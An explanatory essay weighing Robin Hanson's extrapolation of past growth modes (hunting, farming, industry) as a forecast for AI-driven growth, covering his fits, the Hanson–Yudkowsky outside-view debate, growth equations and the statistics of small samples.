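# Whether AI shares the mechanisms that drove past accelerations in economic growth

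## Past accelerations of growth and the forecast that AI will bring another

World economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice in the last ten thousand years, with the spread of farming and with the Industrial Revolution. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that hardly anyone foresaw either change. Some economists and AI researchers now expect artificial intelligence to bring another acceleration, though they disagree widely about its size. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published forecasts into growth scenarios. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply about 0.12 percent of extra growth a year for a decade. At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the 2020s.

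People who expect very fast growth from AI often cite the accelerations that came with farming and industry as precedents. How good these precedents are depends on what caused the two accelerations and whether AI would speed up growth in the same way.

Some vocabulary first. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity, here world output or population, rises in a year. If the rate stays steady, the quantity always takes the same time to double, and one line of arithmetic links the two:

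doubling time in years ≈ 70 ÷ growth rate in percent

A growth mode is a long period in which output or population grows at a roughly steady rate, and a growth transition is the change from one mode to a much faster one. At 0.08 percent a year, output doubles in about 900 years. At 4.3 percent it doubles in about 16 years, and at 30 percent, the threshold for "explosive growth" in much of the AI literature, it doubles in 2.6 years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 on Roodman's figures, so output in the present mode has lately grown by a little under 4 percent a year.

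### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the argument from precedent its best-known form. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he looked for the smallest number of steady growth rates that would reproduce estimates of world output over two million years. Earlier modellers had used population, and Hanson was the first to use output over such a span, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's essay for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving.

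The difference is smaller than it sounds for the early eras. Most of Hanson's numbers came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated early output from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. For hunter-gatherers, "output" is therefore roughly a measure of population. About 10,000 protohumans two million years ago became about 4 million people ten thousand years ago, a 400-fold rise, which averages to one doubling every 230,000 years or so. Hanson's series has only one estimate between those dates, half a million people around 750,000 BC. That estimate is close to what steady growth would predict, but there is very little other evidence that the hunting era had a single steady growth rate.

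Hanson fitted the series in two ways. He first added together four curves, each growing at its own constant rate from the beginning and each becoming the largest in turn. This matched the data well, but one curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, didn't correspond to any era he could name. It seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. So he tried a second formula, constant elasticity of substitution (CES, explained below), which has a parameter for how abruptly one growth mode replaces the next. This formula needed only three curves and fit slightly better. It showed a sharp transition from hunting to farming and a very gradual one from farming to industry.

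In 2008 Hanson retold the story for engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, with rounder numbers. The doubling times compare as follows.

| Mode | 2000 paper, four curves added | 2000 paper, CES | 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 900 years |
| No obvious era | 58 years | – | – |
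| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

On the 2008 figures, farming grew some 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry 60 times as fast as farming.

Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, explains why industry has two doubling times, 15 years and about 6. Economists measured the 15-year pace over the twentieth century. The six-year pace is the one the world is approaching according to the CES formula, because in that fit the transition to industry is still under way, with the new mode overtaking the old only in 2020. The choice of figure affects how well the past supports the claim that history repeats itself. A six-year doubling time makes industry about 150 times as fast as farming and the past speed-ups similar in size, whereas with a 15-year doubling time the speed-ups differ by a factor of four.

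In Hanson's preferred formula, the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, which means growth of more than 11 percent a year. Nobody has yet observed the world economy growing that fast. If the world economy had been halfway to that rate, its doubling time should have shrunk since then, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years.

### From the pattern to a doubling time of weeks

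Hanson assumes that the next transition will multiply the growth rate by about as much as earlier ones did, so he divides the industrial doubling time by that multiple. The CES version uses three past speed-ups: hunting to farming, farming to industry, and an older one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each multiple gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year.

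This estimate, which Hanson called remarkably precise, is precise only because of the formula he chose. His other fit, the plain sum of four curves, gives a next doubling time of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past step repeats. The shortest is under three weeks, and the longest implies growth that a few countries have come near in boom years. The 2008 article gives a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing its own fifteen-year doubling time by 60 and by 250 would instead give three months and three weeks. Getting close to the published range requires starting from six years.

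Hanson also tested his method using only data up to 1900, and the results favour the looser forecast. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the true figure of 37. The CES version, which he prefers and which forecasts a doubling time of weeks, predicted 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was nearly the same as with the full data, but it put the transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that his method was worse at timing than at growth rates.

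The forecast is weaker on timing, which Hanson estimates by counting how many doublings each growth mode lasted. Hunting went through about nine before farming took over, farming went through seven and a half, and industry had gone through more than nine by 2000. If modes last for similar numbers of doublings, the next one was due in 1976 or 1996. If the guide is instead the era of brain growth, which lasted sixteen doublings, the date moves to 2072. In an alternative estimate, Hanson counts only the doublings that occur while a mode is dominant. Industry becomes dominant only in 2020 in this fit, so the dates shift to 2067 and 2075, or to 2120 based on brain growth.

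Hanson's 2004 essay gives an example of how such a transition might start if it were as gradual as the transition to industry. World growth is 6 percent in 2039 and 2040. It reaches 8 percent in 2042, a rise that might be just noticeable, then 14, 50 and 150 percent, and 500 percent in 2046. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson stated the claim in a form that could be proved wrong. He predicted that within a century or so, the economy would shift, in no more than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

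Hanson has stated this forecast with varying confidence. In the May 2000 text, he wrote that the world economy was "likely" to see a dramatic change within a century. By December he had softened this in his abstract, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode that might appear, with a doubling time of days. The 2008 article opens by saying that he expects a discontinuity larger than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he complained on his blog that this was too bold and that his last draft had said only that one "may" come.

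### Why machine intelligence

This arithmetic does not involve computers. Hanson introduces them afterwards, when he asks what kind of innovation could speed up the whole economy by such a factor.

Hanson's answer starts from diminishing returns. If engineers keep improving one part of a complicated system, each further improvement does less for the whole, because the other parts hold it back. The same is true of an economy. In rich countries farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of activity, so a breakthrough confined to one of them cannot bring another acceleration. Even radical nanotechnology, Hanson argues, would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was then less than a tenth of American output. In the 2004 essay he had ruled out space colonisation and new energy sources for the same reason, since people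 spend little on land and energy.

Labour is different. Wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and Hanson counts much of the remaining third as an indirect return to labour too. He calls human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy". So far, machines have mostly helped people do tasks that machines could not do alone, which made people more valuable and kept the economy tied to the slow growth of the human population. A machine that could do almost everything a worker does would remove that limit, since factories can make machines as fast as anyone wants to buy them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that the main bottleneck to industrial growth disappears once AI replaces human guidance and robots replace human hands. Its evidence for extreme speed comes from biology instead of economic history. Living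 things that copy themselves show that peak doubling times of days or weeks are at least physically possible.

This is a persuasive argument about where a cheap substitute would matter most. It is a weaker argument that AI belongs in a series with farming and industry, because Hanson does not try to show that those transitions also began by relieving a shortage of the scarcest input of their time. The speed of the predicted acceleration is also a problem. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he recalled another in which Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer, so a single invention was unlikely to push it quickly into very high growth. Finney reasonably wondered how to reconcile the two essays.

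Hanson's own model of the proposed cause, machine intelligence, also predicts a smaller acceleration than the historical pattern does. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses deliberately cautious assumptions and finds that growth would rise from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, with the economy doubling every 18 months. That is a tenfold acceleration, while the historical pattern implies at least a sixty-fold one. Less cautious versions of such models predict much faster growth and can be reconciled with the pattern, but the forecast then depends on the models' assumptions rather than on the pattern.

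Hanson acknowledges that he knows little about the causes. He writes in the 2008 article that naming the Industrial Revolution does not mean economists understand it well or know precisely how and why it arose. He concedes much the same about all the earlier transitions in the 2004 essay. He does offer a general explanation of why faster modes did not come sooner, which is that each needed the previous one to reach a certain scale. Farming required enough hunters in one place, and industry required enough farmers. This explains the order of events but not what farming or industry did to make growth faster.

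The forecast takes the size of the next acceleration from past growth rates. AI is a guess about what might produce an acceleration of that size, and replacing it with some other invention would not change any number in the extrapolation. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) also names AI as the best candidate for a fourth age, but forecasts much slower growth from the same three eras. It puts their annual growth rates at less than a hundredth of a percent, a fraction of a percent, and single digits, and so expects double digits next, with doubling times measured in years. Holden Karnofsky finds Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but concedes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

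### Two equations for talking about causes

Asking whether AI shares a mechanism with farming or industry requires defining a mechanism, which economists mostly do with two equations, one for output and one for technology.

The equation for output is a production function: it states how much an economy can make from given inputs. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models that they revised in 2025, use a version with three inputs:

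Y = A · F(K, L)^α · W^(1−α)

Y is output and A is the level of technology. K is capital (machines, buildings and tools), L is labour, and W is land and other natural resources. F combines capital and labour so that doubling both doubles the result. The exponent α lies between zero and one, and the lower it is, the more land matters.

Capital is an accumulable factor because people can invest part of this year's output to have more machines next year. Land is a fixed factor because investment can't make more of it. Suppose that α is 0.7, a made-up figure for a farming society. If the numbers of people and ploughs both double on the same land, output rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6, so output per person falls by about a fifth. With α at 0.95, closer to a modern economy, it falls by about 3 percent.

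In the past, when extra food mostly led to population growth, an economy that produced more soon had more workers, so labour behaved much like an accumulable factor. In rich countries today, higher output no longer increases the number of workers, and growth models commonly treat the labour supply as fixed or as growing at a rate that doesn't depend on output.

How much a labour shortage hurts depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If a haulage firm has ten lorries and ten drivers, an eleventh lorry is nearly worthless without an eleventh driver, so the elasticity is close to zero. If the lorries can drive themselves, machines can replace the drivers and the elasticity is very high.

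The usual formula with this property is the one that Hanson borrowed for his second fit, with capital and labour now in the place of his growth modes:

F(K, L) = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε−1)/ε

Here ε is the elasticity and a is the weight on capital. If a is one half and the economy starts with one unit of each input, the effect of multiplying the machines by a hundred, with the number of workers fixed, depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, F almost doubles, but it would never fully double, however many machines were added. With an elasticity of 2, it rises thirtyfold. The scarcer input limits output when the elasticity is below one, but above one, output can keep growing through increases in the abundant input alone. Trammell and Korinek put the present elasticity between capital and labour at no more than one.

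The second equation, the idea production function, describes how technology improves. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

The left side is how much technology improves per unit of time. R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for everything else that affects how productive research is. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people doing research at once. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below one, they partly duplicate each other's work. For example, if λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by about 68 percent. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one. It is positive if they make the next one easier, and negative if they make it harder because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

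Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · R^λ · A^(−β), where β is 1 − φ. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, starts from this form. If φ is one, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If φ is above one, the same researchers produce ever faster growth. If φ is below one, the growth rate falls as technology advances unless research effort increases. The rate then holds steady when the rise in R^λ cancels the fall in A^(−β), which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that this ratio is about one third. On that estimate, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year. The data determine only the ratio, so λ and β could both be large or both be small.

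Growth can accelerate when the two equations feed into each other. More technology means more output. If more output leads to more people, and some of those people have ideas, then R also rises and technology improves faster, even with φ below one. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the exponents and on whether people keep having more children as they get richer.

Most of the explanations that historians and economists have offered for the rise of farming and industry amount to a change in one of these terms. Coal makes W less of a constraint. A better way of passing on knowledge raises δ or λ, and secure property may lead people to invest more of their output in K and R. AI that could do most human work would raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and if it could also do research, firms could buy more R, as they buy machines.

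## Forecasting from a pattern whose cause is unknown

Coal eased the limit that land set on production, and AI that could do most human work would ease the limit that labour sets. This difference alone doesn't make them different kinds of event, because two growth transitions can match at some levels and differ at others. They may have the same trigger (the invention or circumstance that started the change), relieve the same scarcity, or have the same feedback, in which extra output leads to more growth. Or they may share only a measured rise in the growth rate.

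The table compares a hypothetical AI workforce with coal, on a simplified account in which coal caused the Industrial Revolution. (Historians disagree about how much it mattered.)

| Level | Coal | AI workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Deeper mines, and steam engines to pump them dry | Software that can do most paid work |
| Scarcity relieved | Land, since coal replaced wood as fuel | Labour |
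| Feedback | Engines make coal cheaper, and cheap coal makes engines cheaper to run | AI workers earn money that buys computers, which run more AI workers |
| Visible speed-up | Doubling time falls from about 900 years to 15 | Unknown |

The triggers have little in common. The feedbacks are broadly similar, though AI workers might also do research, including designing better AI, whereas steam engines could not design better steam engines. Whether coal and AI match on scarcity depends on how coal's effect is described. They differ if coal relieved a shortage of land, but match if it relieved a shortage of whatever input was holding production back.

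Events can also share deeper mechanisms and still look different in the data. If an AI workforce raised world growth from 4 percent a year to 8, it would have relieved a scarce input and used its output to expand further, but growth would have sped up twofold instead of sixtyfold.

Different causes can also produce the same growth rate at a given moment, so that rate alone is not enough to forecast later growth. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3 in the idea production function, which fits the estimate of one third for their ratio. In two countries, technology grows at 1 percent a year and the number of researchers at 3 percent. In the first, the number of researchers doubles overnight and then continues to grow at 3 percent. In the second, the number starts growing at 6 percent a year without a jump. Sixteen years later, technology grows at about 1.45 percent a year in both countries. After fifty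 years, the rate is 1.1 percent in the first country and falling back toward 1, and 1.9 percent in the second and rising toward 2.

So the level that matters depends on the forecast. The trigger mostly affects when a transition happens, and the feedback affects how far growth rises and whether it stays high. For a given forecast, two events are of the same kind if they share whatever determines the outcome being forecast. Hanson's extrapolation therefore assumes that whatever set the size of past speed-ups will operate again.

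### The outside view and where it applies

Hanson defended this way of forecasting in *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on his blog ("singularity" was his word for a growth transition). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog, objected, and the two resumed the argument that November. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the later posts. They disagreed most about whether a single AI could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson, whose main evidence was the history of growth, put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

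In 1993, the decision researchers Kahneman and Lovallo distinguished two ways to forecast. Forecasters take the inside view when they think through the plan, obstacles and possible course of the case at hand, and the outside view when they look up how similar cases turned out. Hanson's first premise is that people rely too heavily on the inside view and forget how quickly errors pile up when they reason about details.

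Everyday planning provides good evidence for this. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) recounts an experiment in which people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, as they said they had done with similar work in the past.

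Hanson's second premise is that the next transition will belong to a class of similar cases that includes animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He also told readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception, and reminded them of people who thought the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies.

Yudkowsky accepted the experiments but denied that they cover this case. He argued that the outside view should be used only when the past cases and the new one come from the same causes. Christmas shopping meets this condition, because much the same process produces the result every year. His reply, *The Outside View's Domain*, is a dialogue in which Plato argues that waking comes from sleep, so life must come from death, and souls therefore survive in Hades. Plato's opponent asks why a life isn't more like a candle, which doesn't relight after it burns out, and no statistics can settle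 which comparison is right.

Hanson answered in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never called his outside view the only or best one, and that he thought inside and outside views were usually about equally valuable. He granted that in unfamiliar territory people will disagree more about which cases to include and how to describe them. But he argued that unfamiliarity makes inside views worse too, since the forecaster has to guess which few causes matter and how strong they are. This is a fair point, because the novelty of AI weakens the case for extrapolating from past growth without making anyone's model of AI more reliable.

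### Moore's law after the engineers change

In November Yudkowsky described three forecasting methods and when he would use each. If every part of a system is precisely predictable, a forecaster can take a strong inside view and calculate the behaviour of the whole, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first Moon rocket before its launch. The outside view does better on problems like homework, where many earlier cases had similar causes and people tend to be too optimistic. Where the underlying causes have changed, he thinks no earlier cases are similar enough to use and the parts are too poorly understood for a calculation. He would then take what he calls the weak inside view, working through the causes as well as possible and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments lean heavily to one side. This method can support a conclusion like "Things should speed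 up here", but not a figure for the new doubling time.

Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the trend past the point at which a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky accepted extending it from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers produced the trend, and its pace presumably depends partly on how fast they think. If machines that think a million times faster take over the engineering, he argues, the old pace is no longer a guide, and progress should be faster.

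Yudkowsky made this argument in *The Weak Inside View*, and a commenter named Russell disagreed under the LessWrong copy of the post. He said that computers already did much of the work of designing chips, and that each generation needed more of their help just to keep the doubling time from growing, because the remaining problems were harder. Yudkowsky replied that, on Russell's view, chips would improve a hundredfold in ten years, as usual, while their designers did ten million years' worth of thinking.

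The idea production function is consistent with both arguments. If faster thought counts as more research effort and λ is one, a millionfold rise in effort makes technology improve a millionfold faster at first, before diminishing returns set in. If the ratio λ/β is one third, technology ends up a hundred times more advanced than it would have been otherwise, and its growth rate falls back to where it started. That ratio is an estimate for the whole economy and may well be wrong for chips, and the calculation leaves out any further gains in the machines' own speed. Yudkowsky's conclusion about the direction of the effect still looks safe, but the size and duration of the acceleration depend on the ratio, which is not part of his argument.

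### Hammers and names

Hanson disliked the contrast between surface resemblances and deep causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he says that every comparison keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, and that the right features depend on the purpose. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length, the weight of its head and the energy lost to recoil, while judging it as a wall decoration requires its texture and colours. Comparing it with a mask of similar texture and colours is sensible when choosing what to hang on the wall, but silly when estimating the effort of carrying it around. Whether colour counts as a deep feature therefore depends on what the comparison is for. Hanson claims that the useful abstractions for the arrival of machine minds come from the study of innovation and economic growth, and that these make humans, farming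 and industry relevantly similar.

Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that people know which features of a hammer matter because they understand what hammers do. Hanson had said that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass. A thin ten-foot pin has little of either but is awkward to carry, as anyone can tell by imagining fitting it into a toolbox. People therefore derive the list of relevant features from a causal picture. Hanson was also grouping AI with farming and industry to learn something new about AI, but none of his examples used such a grouping to learn something new about hammers. Yudkowsky wrote that to call brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI by the single name "singularity" is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

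He then asked whether the class was just "things that do sudden growth speedups". If so, Hanson can't use it to show that AI will bring a speed-up, because it contains only speed-ups. It can support a forecast of how large one would be only if something keeps the sizes of speed-ups similar.

Hanson replied that the class was not arbitrary. He argued that Yudkowsky's own scenario describes a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on what it knows, and whose growth jumps because a feedback has widened. Economists, he said, have studied such systems for decades, using concepts that thousands of researchers have tested. His claim of similarity therefore rests on the feedback rather than the visible speed-up. Hanson had sketched a feedback a week earlier, when he wrote that tools help people improve other tools, that these chains sometimes close into loops, and that the resulting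 bursts of mutual improvement usually die out quickly. He counted no more than three bursts in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially. This is at least the beginning of a mechanism, but he doesn't show in these posts that farming began with such a burst, or why a burst should multiply growth by 60 or 250 rather than by 5.

He had been more specific about a different forecast. In *Outside View of Singularity* he observed that early adopters of each new growth mode seemed to have gained less over everyone else than those of the mode before, and he suggested three reasons:

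- Fewer generations now fit into one doubling of the economy, so a head start has less time to tell.
- People can copy a new idea without being displaced by those who had it first.
- Regions that depend on each other rise together. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal on outsiders.

He therefore expected only moderate inequality in the next transition. Because he gave reasons and not just a list of doubling times, readers could check whether those reasons apply to AI, and one commenter did so at once. The commenter argued that farming and industrial techniques are hard to keep secret, but that a firm can keep an AI's code on its own server, where others will find it very hard to copy.

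### Cases in which one method or the other should have worked

Yudkowsky's best case against extrapolation is the origin of life, because nobody could have foreseen animals such as squirrels by extending the trends of the nine billion years before it. In that time, nothing in the universe accumulated improvements. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did nothing to make the next star burn longer. Then a molecule appeared that made copies of itself. Suppose, he says, that the odds of such a molecule forming by accident were one in 10^30. Making ten billion copies would raise the odds of coming across the pattern to only one in 10^20. The copying mattered because some copies contained errors. A few of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became common, and their own errors led to better ones still.

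Hanson accepted almost all of this history, adding only that life more likely than not began before the Earth did. The example shows that a change in causes can make every earlier trend useless for forecasting. It supports the weak inside view much less strongly, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He doubts he would have guessed what was coming if he had been a disembodied spirit watching the first replicator with no concept of natural selection. He might have expected it to fill its tidal pool and stop.

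Extrapolation has also had many successes, often without any theory of causes. The essay forecasts are one example. Moore's law may be another. Russell claimed that firms that planned around faster or slower progress did badly, while those that just followed the graph did well, but he named two failures and no successes, so this is more a recollection than a track record. A third example is Hanson's own test on data up to 1900, in which one of his two formulas came close. In all these cases, though, roughly the same causes stayed at work throughout, so Yudkowsky would have expected extrapolation to do well. Extrapolation can fail even when the causes are steady, as he pointed out in 2008 with the example of house prices, which had risen for a long time and then fallen.

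A fairer test for Hanson is a forecast across a change of growth mode. Someone in 1700 who knew the doubling times of his first three modes could have calculated that the number of hunters had grown about 150 times as fast as animal brains, and farming about 250 times as fast as hunting. Dividing farming's doubling time of 900 years by these figures gives a next doubling time of six years or a little under four. The measured doubling time for the twentieth century is fifteen years. An error of a factor of two and a half to four is respectable for a method that ignores causes. The first step also crosses the kind of change that worries Yudkowsky, from biological evolution to human culture. But that step compares the size of brains with the size of a population, and nobody made the forecast in 1700. Anyone who makes it now can choose the series with hindsight.

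Reasoning from causes can go wrong as well. Hanson's example is Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools and then use those tools to build even better ones. His team did build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky attributes the difference between Engelbart's team and the rise of human brains partly to how quickly each one's output fed back into its own abilities.

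Failures like this led Hanson to argue, in *Test Near, Apply Far*, another post from his collection with Yudkowsky, that people should check that a theory works on familiar cases before trusting it on distant ones. His reason was that new theories are easy to invent. He was still making this criticism of AI risk arguments years later, in *Vet Abstractions*. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule therefore protects people from bad theories, but it also makes them miss events like the emergence of human intelligence.

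### What each side would have to show

Hanson would have to show that his class of transitions is more than a list of speed-ups. He could do this most convincingly by identifying a feedback that drove both the farming and industrial transitions, using its strength to explain why growth rose as much as it did, and showing that AI would strengthen the same feedback by a similar factor. He could also make a purely statistical case, but that would require more transitions than have occurred and a rule, fixed in advance, for what belongs in the class.

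Without such a rule, anyone can choose the class to suit the conclusion, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". If one AI suddenly leaves the rest of the world behind, people will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they will say that it resembled farming. If nothing much happens, they will compare the forecasts with failed prophecies of the apocalypse. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later post on LessWrong, makes the same complaint using the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. Nobody would consult the history of growth modes to find out whether the bomb would kill everyone on Earth, but people know that this history is irrelevant only because they have already thought about what bombs do.

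Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the pattern broke. Hanson said there was a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Farming and industry were new too, so Yudkowsky needs more than AI's novelty to support his view. He has to say what determined the size of the earlier accelerations and show that AI changes it. He also needs a track record for his method. In 2008 he wondered how people who extrapolate trends had done against people who reason from causes when the two disagreed about a case in which the causes had changed, and he could not think of an example.

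A critic who wants to replace Hanson's forecast, rather than only doubt it, needs a growth rate. Hanson makes this point in the comments under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where he replies that calling his rates arbitrary is not much use without some other basis for estimating them. The weak inside view predicts only that progress will be faster. That is compatible with an economy that doubles every two weeks, one that doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's own model of machine intelligence, or one whose growth rate rises from 4 percent to 5.

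## Whether two or three past transitions are enough to forecast from

Hanson bases his growth rate on very few cases, which would be a problem even if they were all alike. They also may not be alike, in which case having more of them would not help much.

### The arithmetic of a small sample

To forecast the next transition, Hanson assumes that each speed-up is a random draw from one fixed distribution, so he lists the past values as samples of what could come next. If he is right about the distribution, a textbook formula gives the likely range for the next value.

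As an example, this report uses the speed-ups from Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, 250-fold for farming and 60-fold for industry, to calculate its own 90 percent prediction interval, a range found by a method that captures the next value nine times out of ten.

1. Speed-ups are multiples, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which are 5.52 and 4.09. Assume that the logarithms of all speed-ups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
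2. The average of the two is 4.81, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 122.
3. Their standard deviation is 1.01, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.
4. If 1.01 were known to be the true spread, the interval would extend 1.645 standard deviations either side of the average. But two numbers are a very poor guide to the spread, so statisticians replace 1.645 with 6.31. They also multiply by 1.22, because two numbers fix the average only roughly.
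5. Multiplying 6.31, 1.01 and 1.22 gives about 7.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 2,450. Dividing and multiplying 122 by this factor gives an interval from 0.05 to 300,000.

Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, the economy would double every 300 years at the low end, which is a slowdown, and every 26 minutes at the high end. So we can infer almost nothing about the size of the next speed-up from two cases alone.

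A forecaster can get a narrower range by assuming a spread instead of estimating it. If about two-thirds of all speed-ups lie within a factor of two of the typical one, the interval shrinks to between 30 and 500. With a factor of five it runs from 5 to 3,100, and with a factor of ten from 1.2 to 13,000. The data barely help in choosing between these factors, because two speed-ups that differ by a factor of four would not be very surprising under any of them. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumption, and defending it would require a reason to expect growth transitions to be similar in size.

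A simpler calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. If three speed-ups are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the middle one, so the next speed-up has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the two past ones. Hanson writes that if the pattern holds, growth will speed up by between 60-fold and 250-fold. Even if he is right about the distribution, the odds are two to one against that range. With three past speed-ups, the chance of landing inside their range rises to one half. Hanson estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series won't continue roughly as before. By this calculation, the chance of falling outside the past range is two in three with two past speed-ups, which is higher than his estimate, and one in two with three, which matches only his upper figure. His "roughly" may allow for values a little outside the past range, though.

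### Two, three or four transitions

The sample size depends on which transitions Hanson includes. His longest list, in IEEE Spectrum, has "perhaps five eras" and so four transitions between them. The eras cover the growth of the universe, then of brains, then of the hunting, farming and industrial economies. Hanson calls the two earliest transitions very speculative, and writes that the next one would be the third or the fifth, depending on how one counts.

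To find the first speed-up, Hanson compares the growth rates of two different quantities, the size of the largest brain on Earth and the number of human hunters. He starts from fossil estimates that the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and that brain volume relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years. He says this rate is not directly comparable with the one for hunters, since growth in brain size is not obviously growth in world product.

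The forecast depends heavily on which cases are included. Below is the 90 percent interval for four versions of the list, again calculated for this report from Hanson's figures.

| Cases | Speed-ups | Interval for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry, 2008 article | 250, 60 | 0.05 to 300,000 |
| The same, plus the step from brains to hunters | 150, 250, 60 | 11 to 1,500 |
| The same three steps, CES formula | 160, 240, 150 | 73 to 430 |
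| Four steps, sum of four curves | 150, 270, 15, 4 | 0.2 to 7,500 |

Adding the brains lowers the top of the range by a factor of 200. With the CES formula, the next doubling time is then between five days and a month, even after fully allowing for the small sample. So his forecast of a doubling time of weeks is precise despite the small sample, if the brains belong on the list and the CES formula is the right one. The last row has the most cases but still gives a very wide range, because its speed-ups are so unequal.

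The two speed-ups are also not independent measurements, because the farming growth rate is the new rate in the first transition and the old rate in the second. If the true rate was lower than Hanson thinks, the first speed-up shrinks and the second grows. How regular the pattern looks therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast ancient farming populations grew. If they doubled every 2,000 years instead of every 900, the speed-ups would be nearly equal, at about 115 and 133, and the interval from just these two cases would narrow from 0.05–300,000 to about 55–280.

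### What anyone knows about growth before 1500

The number of past transitions is very uncertain. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the data sets for premodern growth, including archaeological ones that he believed economists had not yet analysed. He tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, which is not what Hanson claimed. He found almost no evidence that the rate rose this way, and concluded that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

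Garfinkel's complaint about the data also weakens Hanson's argument. As far as he could tell, the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long used the same estimates as Kremer for the years after 10,000 BC, and Hanson took his series from De Long.

Errors in the historical estimates weaken some conclusions more than others, though. If the estimate of world population in AD 1 is wrong by a factor of one and a half, as one reader of Garfinkel's study thought it easily could be, the error would badly distort a comparison of growth before and after AD 1. It would affect the average over the whole farming era much less, because output doubled more than seven times in that era and a factor of one and a half is only about half a doubling. So Hanson can be fairly confident that growth in the farming era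 was far faster than in the hunting era and far slower than in the industrial era, but he has much less reason to believe that the farming era had one steady rate.

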